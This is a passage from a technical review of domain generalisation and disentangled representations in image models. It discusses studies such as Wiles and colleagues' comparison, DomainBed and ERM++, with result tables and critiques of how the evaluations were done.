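The experiments covered spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen values, the three shifts described earlier. For a spurious correlation, the training set contained all the images in which label and domain factor followed a fixed pairing, plus $N$ images in which they were independent. $N$ had to be at least 1, because otherwise nothing in the data would show whether the label referred to shape or colour. For low-data drift, $N$ was the number of training images with the rare values.

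The 19 methods included five standard architectures and four hand-written augmentation schemes, such as the random crops and colour changes common on ImageNet. Five more came from domain generalisation, including DANN, CORAL and IRM. The others were two schemes that adapt the model or the weighting of examples, a variational autoencoder, pretraining on ImageNet, and learned augmentation. Wiles and colleagues label the learned augmentation CycleGAN in their results, but they used StarGAN, a single translator that takes the desired value as an input, because most of the domain factors have more than two values. The baseline was a ResNet that sampled rare combinations more often during training, which makes it somewhat stronger than plain ERM.

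They ran every setting with five random seeds and chose hyperparameters on validation data from the training distribution. For unseen hospitals and camera locations, they instead used validation data from domains that appeared in neither training nor testing. They therefore tuned no method on the test domain.

| Shift | Best overall | Also better than the baseline, or consistently high in the ranking |
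|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | CycleGAN augmentation | ImageNet augmentation, pretraining |
| Low-data drift | Pretraining | CycleGAN, ImageNet augmentation, most domain-generalisation methods |
| Unseen values | Pretraining and ImageNet augmentation | DANN, CycleGAN, other hand-written augmentations |

Learned augmentation probably did best under spurious correlation because recolouring the shapes directly breaks the link between colour and label. It helps less with unseen colours, since the translator cannot produce them.

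Pretraining and random recolouring have an advantage over DANN when factor values are missing from the training set, because they bring in outside information and DANN does not. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already seen objects in every colour and from many angles, so a blue heart is not entirely new to it.

Even so, Wiles and colleagues found that DANN generally performed best among the more complex approaches, which in their grouping include domain generalisation, adaptive training and disentanglement. On Camelyon17 with unseen hospitals, DANN and augmentation gave the best results, while pretraining did not help. An adversary could plausibly help there, since hospital labels are available and the differences between hospitals' slides are hard to specify by hand. But DANN's lead over hand-written augmentation was rarely large, and its rank varied across datasets. On iWildCam with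 unseen locations, a vision transformer and a plain fully connected network performed best.

No method was best on every dataset. Random colour changes were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D but lowered accuracy on Camelyon17, where colour carries information about the cells. When Wiles and colleagues swapped the roles on dSprites, making colour the label and leaving some shapes out of training, every method was nearly perfect. Recognising the colour of an unfamiliar shape is much easier for a network than recognising a shape in an unfamiliar colour, so a benchmark with only one of these tasks would be misleading about every method in the study. With smaller training sets, hand-written augmentation did badly, while pretraining and learned augmentation still helped.

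The study reached a more hopeful conclusion than Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had found nothing clearly better than ERM. But most of the progress came from pretraining and augmentation, and little came from methods that try to make the representation independent of the domain factor.

### Do separated factors recombine?

The comparison by Wiles and colleagues does not explain why separation helped so little. The networks may have failed to separate the factors, or separated them without generalising better. Work on disentangled representations tests this more directly, usually by leaving some combinations of familiar values out of the training data. A network that has learned shape and size as separate factors should handle a large heart even if it trained only on small hearts and large squares.

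Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, measured how well variational autoencoders reconstructed images they had not trained on. The models succeeded when training left out a single combination of all the factors, such as a heart of one particular size, angle and position. They failed when training left out every image with a particular combination of only some factors, such as all squares on the right-hand side of the image, whatever their size and angle. In their tests, models that separated the factors better did not generalise better.

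Montero and colleagues then removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factor values, which is the best separation any encoder could achieve, and the outcome was the same. This is stronger evidence than a poor score from a trained autoencoder, because an imperfect encoder cannot be the cause. They concluded that separated representations are not sufficient for the harder forms of generalisation, though such representations can still help with interpretability and reduce the data needed for some later tasks.

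A follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), examined why models that separate the factors well still fail. Such models did worst when factors interact, so that changing one alters the effect of another. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) built on this finding in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* to develop a new kind of network layer, described below.

The failure also occurs in models other than autoencoders. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) tested 17 learning approaches with various architectures and types of supervision. The models had moderate success on simple artificial data such as Shapes3D and did much worse on more realistic images and harder splits. Larger networks did not generalise better.

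### Evidence that better separation helps

Other studies have found a benefit from disentanglement. In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) built a robotics dataset with one million simulated images and more than 1,800 annotated photographs of the same setup. Its factors are correlated, unlike those of dSprites. They trained many autoencoders and found that disentanglement predicted out-of-distribution performance on a later task well.

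Their tests distinguish two cases that other papers often mix. In the first, the encoder has trained on the kind of image that appears at test time, but the predictor that reads its representation has not. In the second, the images are new to the encoder too. Domain generalisation is the second, harder case, because a network that has never trained on sketches has both an encoder and a classifier that are untested on them. The first case is closer to domain adaptation. The finding is also a correlation across trained models, and whatever made some of them separate the factors well may have improved their predictions in some other way.

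*Transferring disentangled representations* (2024) examined whether separation learned on one dataset carries over to another. A representation learned on one synthetic dataset could usually be reused to classify the factors it shared with the other, though orientation was an exception. A representation learned on coloured dSprites identified the floor and wall colours in Shapes3D from a single dimension of the code, without further training. These results are for pairs of synthetic datasets with well-defined factors, which are much more alike than a photo and a sketch.

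### A test that reads the encoder directly

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, objected that Montero and colleagues had judged the models by the images their decoders produced. A poor image may reflect a weak decoder, and a good one may come from a network that copies its input. They therefore tested the encoder. They removed every image with a chosen combination of shape and size and trained the model on the rest. They then trained a small classifier to predict the factors from the codes of the training images, and tested it on the codes of the removed images.

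The table shows how often the classifier got both shape and size right, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For comparison, it also gives the score on a random sample of test images, in which no combination was new.

| Model | dSprites, new / random | Shapes3D, new / random | MPI3D, new / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.0 / 89.4 | 14.8 / 99.9 | 2.3 / 91.3 |
| FactorVAE | 0.9 / 77.1 | 6.4 / 98.1 | 0.0 / 88.6 |
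| WeakDE (a few labels) | 0.0 / 79.0 | 7.8 / 99.8 | 0.0 / 83.4 |
| PartedVAE (a few labels) | 0.0 / 48.5 | 30.3 / 88.9 | 0.0 / 60.6 |
| MTD (all factors labelled) | 0.0 / 99.6 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 95.4 |

β-VAE is a variational autoencoder with a stronger penalty on the information in its code. MTD resembles a two-code model with one code for every factor, and it trains on labels for all of them. It was nearly perfect on random test images and never better than guessing on new combinations.

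Part of this collapse may come from the test itself. When a researcher removes all large cubes, every cube left in training is small, so a classifier can learn a spurious correlation between being a cube and being small. On the removed MPI3D images, β-VAE scored 89.0 for shape and 3.7 for size, as one would expect if the classifier recognised the object and then inferred the wrong size from it. Mahon and colleagues argued that a linear classifier could not learn such a relationship, yet linear classifiers usually did even worse. Their argument is weaker where a factor has only two values, as object size does in MPI3D, because a linear classifier can then count "cube" as evidence for "small".

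Most of these models had not separated the factors, so the low scores also do not show that separation is useless. Mahon and colleagues measured how well each factor could be predicted from the single neuron that best represented it. On dSprites this score ranged from 6 to 41 out of 100, while a network using all the neurons scored between 49 and nearly 100, which means each factor was still spread over many neurons.

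Models that separated the factors better were also more accurate on new combinations. Over all three datasets, the single-neuron score had a correlation of 0.85 with this accuracy, compared with 0.11 to 0.57 for older measures of disentanglement. This contradicts Montero and colleagues, who found no relationship. But accuracy on dSprites and MPI3D was so close to chance that there was almost no variation to correlate, so the evidence comes mostly from Shapes3D, the easiest of the three.

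### What carries over to adversarial training

Most of the models in these tests are variational autoencoders without an adversary. The exceptions are FactorVAE, which trains a discriminator to detect dependence between the coordinates of the code, and WeakDE, which uses adversarial training to push the code for each factor towards a chosen distribution. Neither has a domain classifier like DANN's. The models in these tests also try to separate every factor from every other, while DANN has to remove only one labelled factor and a two-code model has to separate only two groups of factors.

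The decoder's failure with true factor values also applies to any method that has to generate new combinations, because an adversary can at best match that perfect separation. Two-code models and image translators rely on such a decoder when they combine the content of a photographed dog with the style of a sketch. Unlike the autoencoders in Montero's tests, however, the decoder in Mathieu and colleagues' swap training gets some feedback on new combinations from a discriminator.

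A label classifier that uses only the content code has an easier task because it does not need to combine content with style. The tests of the encoder matter more for such a classifier. If an encoder assigns the wrong shape to a heart because the heart is unusually large, the content code is wrong before it reaches the classifier, and an adversary that compared only the training combinations has not prevented this error.

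New combinations of familiar factors are also an easier test than a new domain. They resemble the problem in Waterbirds, where waterbirds over land are rare but both waterbirds and land appear in the training data. When the sketches in PACS are held out, the training data contain no images in that style. Failure on new combinations is therefore a reason to doubt that a method will work on new domains, but success doesn't show that it will.

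### Wider codes and easier splits

Several later studies found conditions under which networks do recombine factors. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) represents each factor by a vector, whereas many disentanglement methods use a single number. Yang and colleagues trained on a random tenth of all factor combinations, tested on the rest, and let a simple classifier learn from 500 labelled examples. With vectors, FactorVAE's accuracy on Shapes3D rose from 39% to 96%, and that of β-TCVAE, a related autoencoder, from 47% to 98%.

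Separation does not obviously explain these gains. β-TCVAE's score on a standard measure of disentanglement fell from 0.65 to 0.31 as its accuracy doubled. That measure suits codes with one number per factor, so it may understate the separation in the wider codes. But wider codes also carry more information about each factor, which alone could help a simple classifier.

The random split is a much easier test than removing every image with a given shape and size, because a tenth of Shapes3D is 48,000 images, in which nearly every pair of values occurs many times. This probably explains much of the disagreement with Mahon and colleagues, whose models also did well on random splits.

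### Drawing each factor in the image

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a very small problem to look for the cause of the decoder's failure. A network receives two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and must draw a grey image with one blurred dot at that position. Separate input neurons carry the two coordinates, so the factors are perfectly separated from the start. Training covers every value of $x$ and every value of $y$, but leaves out the combinations that fall in a square block in the middle of the image.

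When they asked for a dot inside the block, the network drew several dots. It had memorised the training images, and its output combined those that shared the requested $x$ or the requested $y$. Measurements showed that the hidden layers mixed the two coordinates, which had been separate at the input. Changing how the neurons encoded the coordinates did not help, even with codes that spread each coordinate over many neurons, much like the vectors that Yang and colleagues recommend.

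Two changes did help, and both made the network turn each factor into its own image. One gave every value of $x$ and of $y$ its own image-sized grid of weights and penalised complicated grids. The grids then tended towards stripes, vertical for each $x$ and horizontal for each $y$, which later layers could intersect. The other added training images that each showed one of these stripes for a single coordinate. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross at positions it had never trained on. When the training set also included some ordinary dots from outside the missing region, the network drew a dot in the right place.

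Stripes greatly reduced the amount of data needed. For an image $N$ pixels wide, the number of dots needed to reach 90% accuracy without stripes grew roughly as $N^3$. With stripes, about $2N$ stripes and $7N$ dots were enough. Doubling the width of the image therefore multiplies the data needed by about eight without stripes and by two with them.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a toy problem and do not claim that the remedies apply universally. For example, it is hard to produce an image of "sketchiness" without an object in it. The experiment does explain how a perfect separation in one layer can be lost in the next, and this explanation applies to any two-code model whose loss acts only on the codes.

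### Why the directions should be at right angles

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, assumed that a model generalises to all combinations of factor values and proved what its representation must then look like. In their setup, the encoder is fixed, there are $k$ factors with two values each, and gradient descent trains a linear classifier for every factor on some of the combinations. For every permitted training set, the classifiers must be right on all combinations, and their probabilities must be the same whichever set they learned from. The permitted sets are either all those with just over half the combinations, or all those with one combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in a single factor.

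Under these conditions, the representation of a combination $c$ must be a sum with one vector per factor, and the changes for different factors must be perpendicular:

$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}, \qquad (u_{i,1} - u_{i,0}) \perp (u_{j,1} - u_{j,0}) \quad \text{for } i \ne j$$

In this setting, the two properties are also sufficient. A representation needs at least $k$ dimensions, however many values each factor has.

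A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the right angle. A blue square is at $(0,0)$, and changing the square to a circle adds $(1,0)$. The training images show a blue square, a blue circle and a red square, so the red circle is a new combination. Gradient descent on a logistic loss tends towards the boundary with the widest margin.

| Changing blue to red adds | Red square | Boundary learned for shape | Red circle | Prediction for the red circle |
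|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$, a right angle | $(0, 1)$ | First coordinate = ½ | $(1, 1)$ | Circle, correct |
| $(-1, 1)$, 135° | $(-1, 1)$ | First coordinate = ½ | $(0, 1)$ | Square, wrong |

In both rows, the representation is the sum of a shape vector and a colour vector, and some linear classifier correctly classifies all four objects. In the second row, that classifier adds the two coordinates and labels anything above ½ a circle. Training does not find it, because the simpler boundary has a wider margin on the three available images. Whether a classifier works on a new combination therefore depends on the geometry of the representation as well as the information it contains. The right angles here are in the representation, whereas those used by Timilsina and colleagues concern how an image's pixels change.

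Uselis and colleagues measured how closely modern pretrained encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families come to this ideal. A sum of one vector per factor explained 40% to 60% of the variance in the relevant part of the representation, against 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different factors were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 for an untrained network. In all three datasets, models closer to the ideal were more accurate on combinations that the classifiers had not trained on. This is again a correlation, and a generally better encoder may both come closer to the ideal and be more accurate. The theorem also treats the encoder as fixed and assumes that every permitted training set gives identical predictions, which is only roughly true of real training.

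These encoders learned from very large image collections without an adversary against a domain factor, so partial separation of this kind evidently arises without an explicit loss for it. This fits the experiments by Wiles and colleagues, in which pretraining performed well.

### Separation through many tasks

Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026), in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, separated the hidden factors through the network's architecture and training tasks. The network has a narrow layer whose neurons form groups, and only the most active neuron in each group passes on a signal. It learns many classification tasks at once, each depending on the hidden factors in a different way.

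They prove that if the network solves enough different tasks perfectly, each group ends up representing exactly one factor and each neuron one value of it. The proof assumes that the groups match the factors in size, and it requires at least as many tasks as there are factor values in total, which is 25 for five factors with five values each. In outline, the answers to sufficiently different tasks together determine every factor, and a layer with one active neuron per group cannot hold any other encoding that a linear output layer could use.

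Three of five runs with 30 tasks reached a perfect solution, and in those runs each group represented one factor. The separation also appeared when the groups were larger than necessary. When Gutheil and colleagues added five factors that affected the input but none of the tasks, all five runs solved the tasks and represented the relevant factors cleanly. Those extra factors behave like domain factors, and the network learned to ignore them without domain labels or an adversary. Unlike in PACS, however, the irrelevant factors were unrelated to every task, so they could not serve as shortcuts.

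They next trained a small classifier on a new task, leaving one pair of factor values out of the training data. On a version of dSprites with colours, the classifier scored above 0.999 on the unseen pair when given the separated representation and 0.938 when given the image itself. A score of 1 means that every positive example is ranked above every negative one, and 0.5 is chance. Another test, on artificial vectors, is closer to ignoring a domain factor. The new task did not depend on the first factor, which had a single value in all the training examples. On all other values of that factor, the classifier scored 0.999 with the separated representation and 0.864 with the original input.

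The encoders that produced the separated representations seem to have trained on combinations from the whole range, so the missing pairs and values were new only to the small classifier. This is the easier of the two cases in Dittadi and colleagues' tests. The results support the claim that a classifier benefits from separated factors when the encoder already handles the test inputs, but they do not show that the encoder would separate the factors of an image with a shape or colour it had never processed.

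Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz designed a layer for interacting factors that works on a representation storing each property with its role, such as "colour: red" or "shape: square". Attention, the mechanism by which transformers select relevant information, then looks up a property by its role. In one test, training left out red squares, and the network had to produce the result of replacing one property of an object with that of another object. The new layer had a lower error on the missing combinations than a standard attention layer or a ResNet layer, including when shape and colour interacted. However, the factors were supplied directly, and the comparison covered only single layers. They left for later work an encoder that extracts such a representation from pixels and still does so in a new domain.

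## Benchmark and field comparisons on unseen domains

Most papers that introduced a method for separating content from domain factors reported that it beat ERM on unseen domains. When other researchers ran the methods and ERM under equal conditions, most of those gains shrank or disappeared. A score on an unseen domain depends on the method but also on the network, its pretrained weights, the optimiser, the image augmentation and how hyperparameters are chosen. Many papers gave their baseline a small network and little tuning, and some did not say how they chose hyperparameters, so they may have used the test domain to choose them.

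### How much ordinary training can vary

Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021), in *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured how far ERM's accuracy on PACS moves when only these other choices change. They trained six networks with two optimisers, Adam and SGD, and ran SGD with and without augmentation. Each figure below is the average over the four held-out domains, calculated from their scores for each domain:

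| Network | Adam | SGD | SGD with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 65.4% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 74.1% | 78.9% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.1% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Inception-ResNet | 77.7% | 86.5% | 89.0% |

The scores in this table span almost 24 points, although every model was trained with ERM. In 2018, Li, Tian and colleagues reported that their class-conditional adversary raised AlexNet's accuracy from 65.3% to 69.3%. AlexNet starts from almost the same score in this table, and changing the optimiser and adding augmentation raises it by twice as much. Sivaprasad and colleagues tuned on the test domain, so all the scores in the table are somewhat optimistic, but the differences between them are still informative.

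Augmentation helped most on sketches, where it raised AlexNet's accuracy from 60.4% to 69.2%; adversarial training had gained 6 points there. Random colour changes and occasional conversion to grey make colour a less useful feature, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features. It separates content from domain crudely, using hand-written rules, but needs neither domain labels nor a second network.

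ERM may also separate content from domain factors to some degree on its own. Sivaprasad and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits whose backgrounds revealed the label. Each digit class had its own shade of grey in one domain and its own texture in another. The network's accuracy on plain digits was 16.4% after training on the shaded digits, 14.8% after training on the textured ones, and 24% after training on both. Shape is the only one of these cues that works in both domains, so training on both somewhat encourages the network to use it. At 24%, though, it still used shape very little. On PACS, accuracy on the held-out domain rose as they added training domains while keeping the number of training images constant.

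This argument relies on every class appearing in every training domain, as in PACS. Sivaprasad and colleagues also built a harder version in which each class lacks one randomly chosen domain. For example, the training set might contain no sketched dogs and no photographed horses, and the test consists of these missing combinations. Style now helps to predict the class during training, and networks did worse than in the standard test even though they had trained on all four styles. A method that masks domain-specific features beat ERM by 8% on average. Separation seems to help more here than in the standard test, which agrees with Goel and colleagues' results on spurious correlations.

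### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a shared test suite for comparing methods with all other choices fixed. The figures below come from the first version of their paper, posted in July 2020. It covers nine algorithms, including ERM, DANN, the class-conditional CDANN, CORAL and IRM, and seven datasets. Six of the datasets appeared above: Coloured MNIST, rotated MNIST, VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet. The seventh, TerraIncognita, has 24,788 photos of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations.

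On the five photo and drawing datasets, every algorithm started from the same ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights and used the same augmentation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and held-out domain. They trained on 80% of each training domain and used the rest to choose among the settings. They repeated the whole study twice with new random choices, so the error bars reflect randomness in both the hyperparameter search and training. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

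*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reports that ERM beat the best previously published result on all four datasets where it compared them. ERM scored 85.7% on PACS (previous best 84.5%), 77.4% on VLCS (75.9%), 67.5% on OfficeHome (65.5%) and 98.0% on rotated MNIST (97.2%). The paper suggests that the larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning were probably responsible, along with a larger training set for rotated MNIST, and that the earlier methods might improve similarly with the same changes.

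DANN and CDANN did receive it, and they did not overtake ERM:

| Dataset | ERM | DANN | CDANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 52.0% | 51.5% | 51.9% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.6% | 82.8% |
| OfficeHome | 67.5% | 65.4% | 65.6% |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Average | 67.0% | 66.4% | 66.1% |

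The best average, 67.2%, belonged to CORAL, which uses no adversary. That is 0.2 points above ERM.

DANN's 1.3-point gain on VLCS looks real, because the standard error of each score is 0.3 and DANN stayed ahead under all three rules that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried for choosing hyperparameters. It trailed just as consistently on OfficeHome and DomainNet. On PACS and TerraIncognita, which method scored higher depended on the rule, so those differences are probably noise.

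The drop in accuracy on DomainNet may not be specific to adversarial training. IRM, MMD and two other methods also scored below ERM, and only CORAL and one meta-learning method beat it, by 0.6 points each. DomainNet is the largest dataset in the suite, and Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) later found in *ERM++* that DomainBed's cap on training steps leaves models under-trained on many datasets. An extra loss that competes with the label loss would do the most harm when the network has not finished learning the labels, although no experiment here isolates that cause.

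Li, Tian and colleagues found that adversarial training helped most on the PACS sketches, but in DomainBed both adversarial methods scored below ERM on that domain. ERM reached 79.1%, DANN 75.2% and CDANN 71.8%. The two adversarial scores have standard errors of 2.8 and 3.9 points, so a single run of either method could easily have come out ahead of ERM or far behind it. Adversarial training may also help a pretrained ResNet-50 with colour augmentation less than it helped AlexNet.

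Giving every algorithm 20 search trials may have put the adversarial methods at a disadvantage. ERM has only the ordinary training settings, such as learning rate and batch size, while DANN adds the weight of the adversary, the number of domain-classifier updates per encoder update, a gradient penalty and several more. The same 20 trials therefore covered DANN's settings much more thinly. A larger search might raise DANN's score, but anyone using the method would then need more compute to tune it than to tune ERM.

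### Choosing a model without seeing the test domain

The table above uses training-domain validation, which keeps the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the comparison with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, and again with selection by accuracy on labelled images from the test domain. They do not regard the last method as a valid benchmark, and they limited it to 20 evaluations per algorithm with no early stopping.

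| Rule for choosing hyperparameters | ERM | DANN | CDANN | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.4% | 66.1% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 61.2% | 61.1% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Test domain | 68.9% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 69.4% (MMD) |

Access to test labels during model selection raised ERM's score by 1.9 points. Under any one selection rule, no method beat ERM by more than 0.9 points. Researchers who tuned their own method on the test domain and compared it with an ERM score from training-domain validation could therefore report a gain of about two points even if their method was no better than ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers treat the selection rule as part of the method and flag any result that relied on test labels.

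Leave-one-domain-out selection gave the lowest scores, even though it looks closer to the real task because it rewards settings that work on a domain the model has not trained on. Most of ERM's drop comes from Coloured MNIST. Without that dataset, ERM loses only 0.8 points, while DANN loses 2.3. Part of DANN's loss comes from rotated MNIST, where its accuracy on digits rotated by 15° averaged 78.1% with a standard error of 16.5 points. At least one of the three repeats must have failed badly, whereas ERM scored 99% on the same task every time.

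The rule also fails for adversarial training when there are few domains. Coloured MNIST has three, so holding one out for testing leaves two for training, and cross-validation trains each candidate on only one. The domain classifier then has nothing to distinguish, so cross-validation cannot show how strong the adversary should be.

The hardest domain of Coloured MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses, shows how much can depend on selection:

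| Rule for choosing hyperparameters | ERM | DANN | CDANN | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 10.1% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 10.0% | 10.2% | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| Test domain | 30.0% | 29.3% | 40.5% | 65.2% |

A model that ignores colour would score about 75% here. Colour predicts the label as well in the validation images as in the training images, so the first rule favours models that rely on it. The last row shows that some settings of CDANN and IRM do reduce this reliance. DANN did no better than ERM, as expected, because marginal invariance still allows a model to use colour. By the earlier calculation, a class-conditional adversary starts to remove colour only at a weight of about 21. DomainBed drew the weight between 0.01 and 100 on a logarithmic scale, so only three or four of the 20 trials would have exceeded 21. Without labels from the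 test domain, one cannot recognise those trials as the good ones.

### Later versions and copied scores

DomainBed's results changed as the project grew. A table in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists ERM's average on the same seven datasets as 66.6%, down from 67.0%, and its Coloured MNIST comparison includes 13 published alternatives to ERM, up from eight in the first version. ERM's score fell by about a point on both OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. These changes are as large as most differences between methods.

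Many later papers reuse these scores instead of rerunning the old methods. Bui and colleagues (2021) used the same 66.6% ERM average to show an advantage for mDSDI. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, list ERM at 68.9% and DANN at 68.7%, averaged over four datasets. Their four ERM scores are identical to those in the 2022 table. Their four DANN scores are within 0.1 points of those in *ERM++*, although separate runs of DANN typically differ by about half a point. Both papers very probably took the DANN scores from DomainBed's 2021 version, so the evidence that places DANN just behind ERM in the 2026 table is about five years old.

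Mixing sources can also distort a comparison. Teterwak and colleagues report averages over five datasets of 62.6% for DANN and 64.2% for ERM, a gap of 1.6 points. But the ERM scores in the 2022 table average 63.3% on the same datasets, which would put DANN only 0.7 points behind.

### A stronger baseline

Teterwak and colleagues asked how much accuracy ERM gains from better training alone. Their recipe, ERM++, trains until accuracy on the validation images stops improving, then trains again on all the data, including those images. It starts from ImageNet weights that another team had trained to withstand image corruptions. It trains the new classification layer by itself for a few hundred steps before updating the rest of the network, and it averages the network's parameters during training. None of these steps requires a loss that compares domains.

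With a ResNet-50, ERM++ averaged 68.9% on the five datasets, 4.7 points above ERM. Removing parameter averaging lowered accuracy the most, to 65.9%. The average was 67.6% without the better starting weights and 67.7% without the second round of training. In the same table, the two-code model mDSDI scored 65.1% and CORAL 64.5%.

The starting weights can affect accuracy on unseen domains more than any of the methods do. Teterwak and colleagues tried four sets of ImageNet weights for the same ResNet-50, and average accuracy on unseen domains ranged from 62.3% to 68.4%. Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict these averages. The set with the lowest average had 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet, while the standard weights had 76.1% on ImageNet and averaged 66.6% on unseen domains.

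Alignment could still improve a well-trained model. SWAD, an earlier method that also averages parameters during training, scored 66.9% alone and 67.3% with CORAL, with gains on four of the five datasets. This small improvement is about the same as CORAL's gain over plain ERM. Teterwak and colleagues did not combine DANN with ERM++, so their table does not show whether an adversary would add a similar amount.

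Yeom and colleagues offer better evidence for alignment, though their method has no adversary. Their loss pulls each image's features towards the average features of the same class in the other training domains, which is a form of class-conditional invariance. On VLCS, adding this loss to ERM raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%. Adding meta-learning raised it to 80.2%, and blending the features of different images raised it to 81.0%. The full method averaged 73.0% on their four datasets. ERM++ averages 73.4% on the same four without alignment, or 72.3% from the standard ImageNet weights. A good alignment method and a good training recipe therefore each improve on the 2021 baseline of 68.9% by a similar amount, but a run combining them is needed to tell whether the gains add up.

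The same paper also compares methods on datasets where the classes are very unevenly distributed and the rare classes differ between domains. DANN trailed ERM on four of the five datasets, scoring 68.7% against 75.3% on the TerraIncognita version. CDANN, which should handle label shift better, scored 70.3% on that version and was no better than DANN on average. Yeom and colleagues took these baseline scores from a 2022 study. ERM reaches 97.1% on the PACS version, far above its usual score on an unseen style, which suggests that the test domains also appeared in training. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much alignment harms accuracy under label shift than of how well it generalises to new domains.

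### Hospitals, satellites and operating theatres

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that drawing styles are the right test. Someone who needs to classify cartoons can label a few, whereas a hospital that buys a diagnostic model may have no labelled scans of its own. Web images have a further weakness as a benchmark, because the web data now used to pretrain networks may contain the same images. Teterwak and colleagues checked 200 random images from each dataset against LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They found duplicates of 9% of the PACS images, 8% of those from OfficeHome and 7.5% of those from DomainNet, but none for TerraIncognita, VLCS or two datasets from the WILDS benchmark.

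WILDS collects datasets in which the differences between domains arose in practice. Teterwak and colleagues tested ERM++ on two of them, the FMoW satellite images and a version of the Camelyon17 tissue images from different hospitals. With a ResNet-50, ERM++ reached 48.1% accuracy on the satellite images and 89.4% on the tissue images. Starting instead from DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images, raised accuracy to 54.8% and 95.9%, cutting the error on the tissue images from 10.6% to 4.1%. This test did not include an adversarial method.

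The best evidence that adversarial training helps on hospital data is still the comparison by Wiles and colleagues, in which DANN and augmentation did best on Camelyon17. Hospitals seem to be a relatively favourable case for adversarial training because they differ mainly in staining and scanning, which have little to do with whether the tissue contains a tumour.

Many hospitals, however, have labelled data from only one centre, so a domain classifier has no domains to compare. *RobustSurg* (Ali, Richards and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for surgical video, where the task is to label every pixel as an organ, an instrument or background. The method normalises each image's features, as MUNIT's content encoder does, then uses another module to restore information the task needs that normalisation removed. It also suppresses feature correlations that change when the researchers alter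 an image's appearance. They trained on one public set of gall-bladder operations and tested on video they had annotated from other surgical centres.

On the new centres, the overlap between predicted and true regions was nearly 23% better than with DeepLabv3+, a standard segmentation network, and 10% to 32% better than with existing specialised methods. If both comparisons use the same scale, at least one specialised method did worse than DeepLabv3+. The gain was similar, at nearly 22%, when the model was trained on polyp images taken under white light and tested on images taken under narrow-band light, which drastically changes colour and contrast.

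These gains are much larger than any in DomainBed. A single training centre gives ERM no variation between centres to learn from, so a separation method has more room to help. But the method's inventors produced these figures and ran the baselines themselves. The history of PACS is a reason to wait for an independent run before relying on the size of the gain.

### Fresh comparisons from 2026

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks for a new comparison of models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Following DomainBed's approach, they gave every method its default settings plus ten random trials, selected models on the training domains, and averaged the final scores over several seeds.

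One of the nine methods, JAT, is a descendant of DANN. It applies gradient reversal to the features of each input type and again to the combined features. The table compares it with ERM on domains held out from training. The last column gives the accuracy of a model that trained on the test domain:

| Task and input | ERM | JAT | Trained on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and audio | 59.8% | 63.0% | 71.1% |
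| Kitchen actions, video and motion | 62.9% | 65.5% | 75.6% |
| Kitchen actions, audio and motion | 57.3% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Kitchen actions, all three | 63.0% | 65.9% | 74.5% |
| Human, animal and cartoon actions, video and audio | 68.9% | 69.8% | 92.8% |
| Human, animal and cartoon actions, video and motion | 68.1% | 69.3% | 92.0% |
| Human, animal and cartoon actions, audio and motion | 55.6% | 56.5% | 80.3% |
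| Human, animal and cartoon actions, all three | 67.9% | 69.9% | 91.7% |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 70.9% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, video, audio and text | 65.6% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

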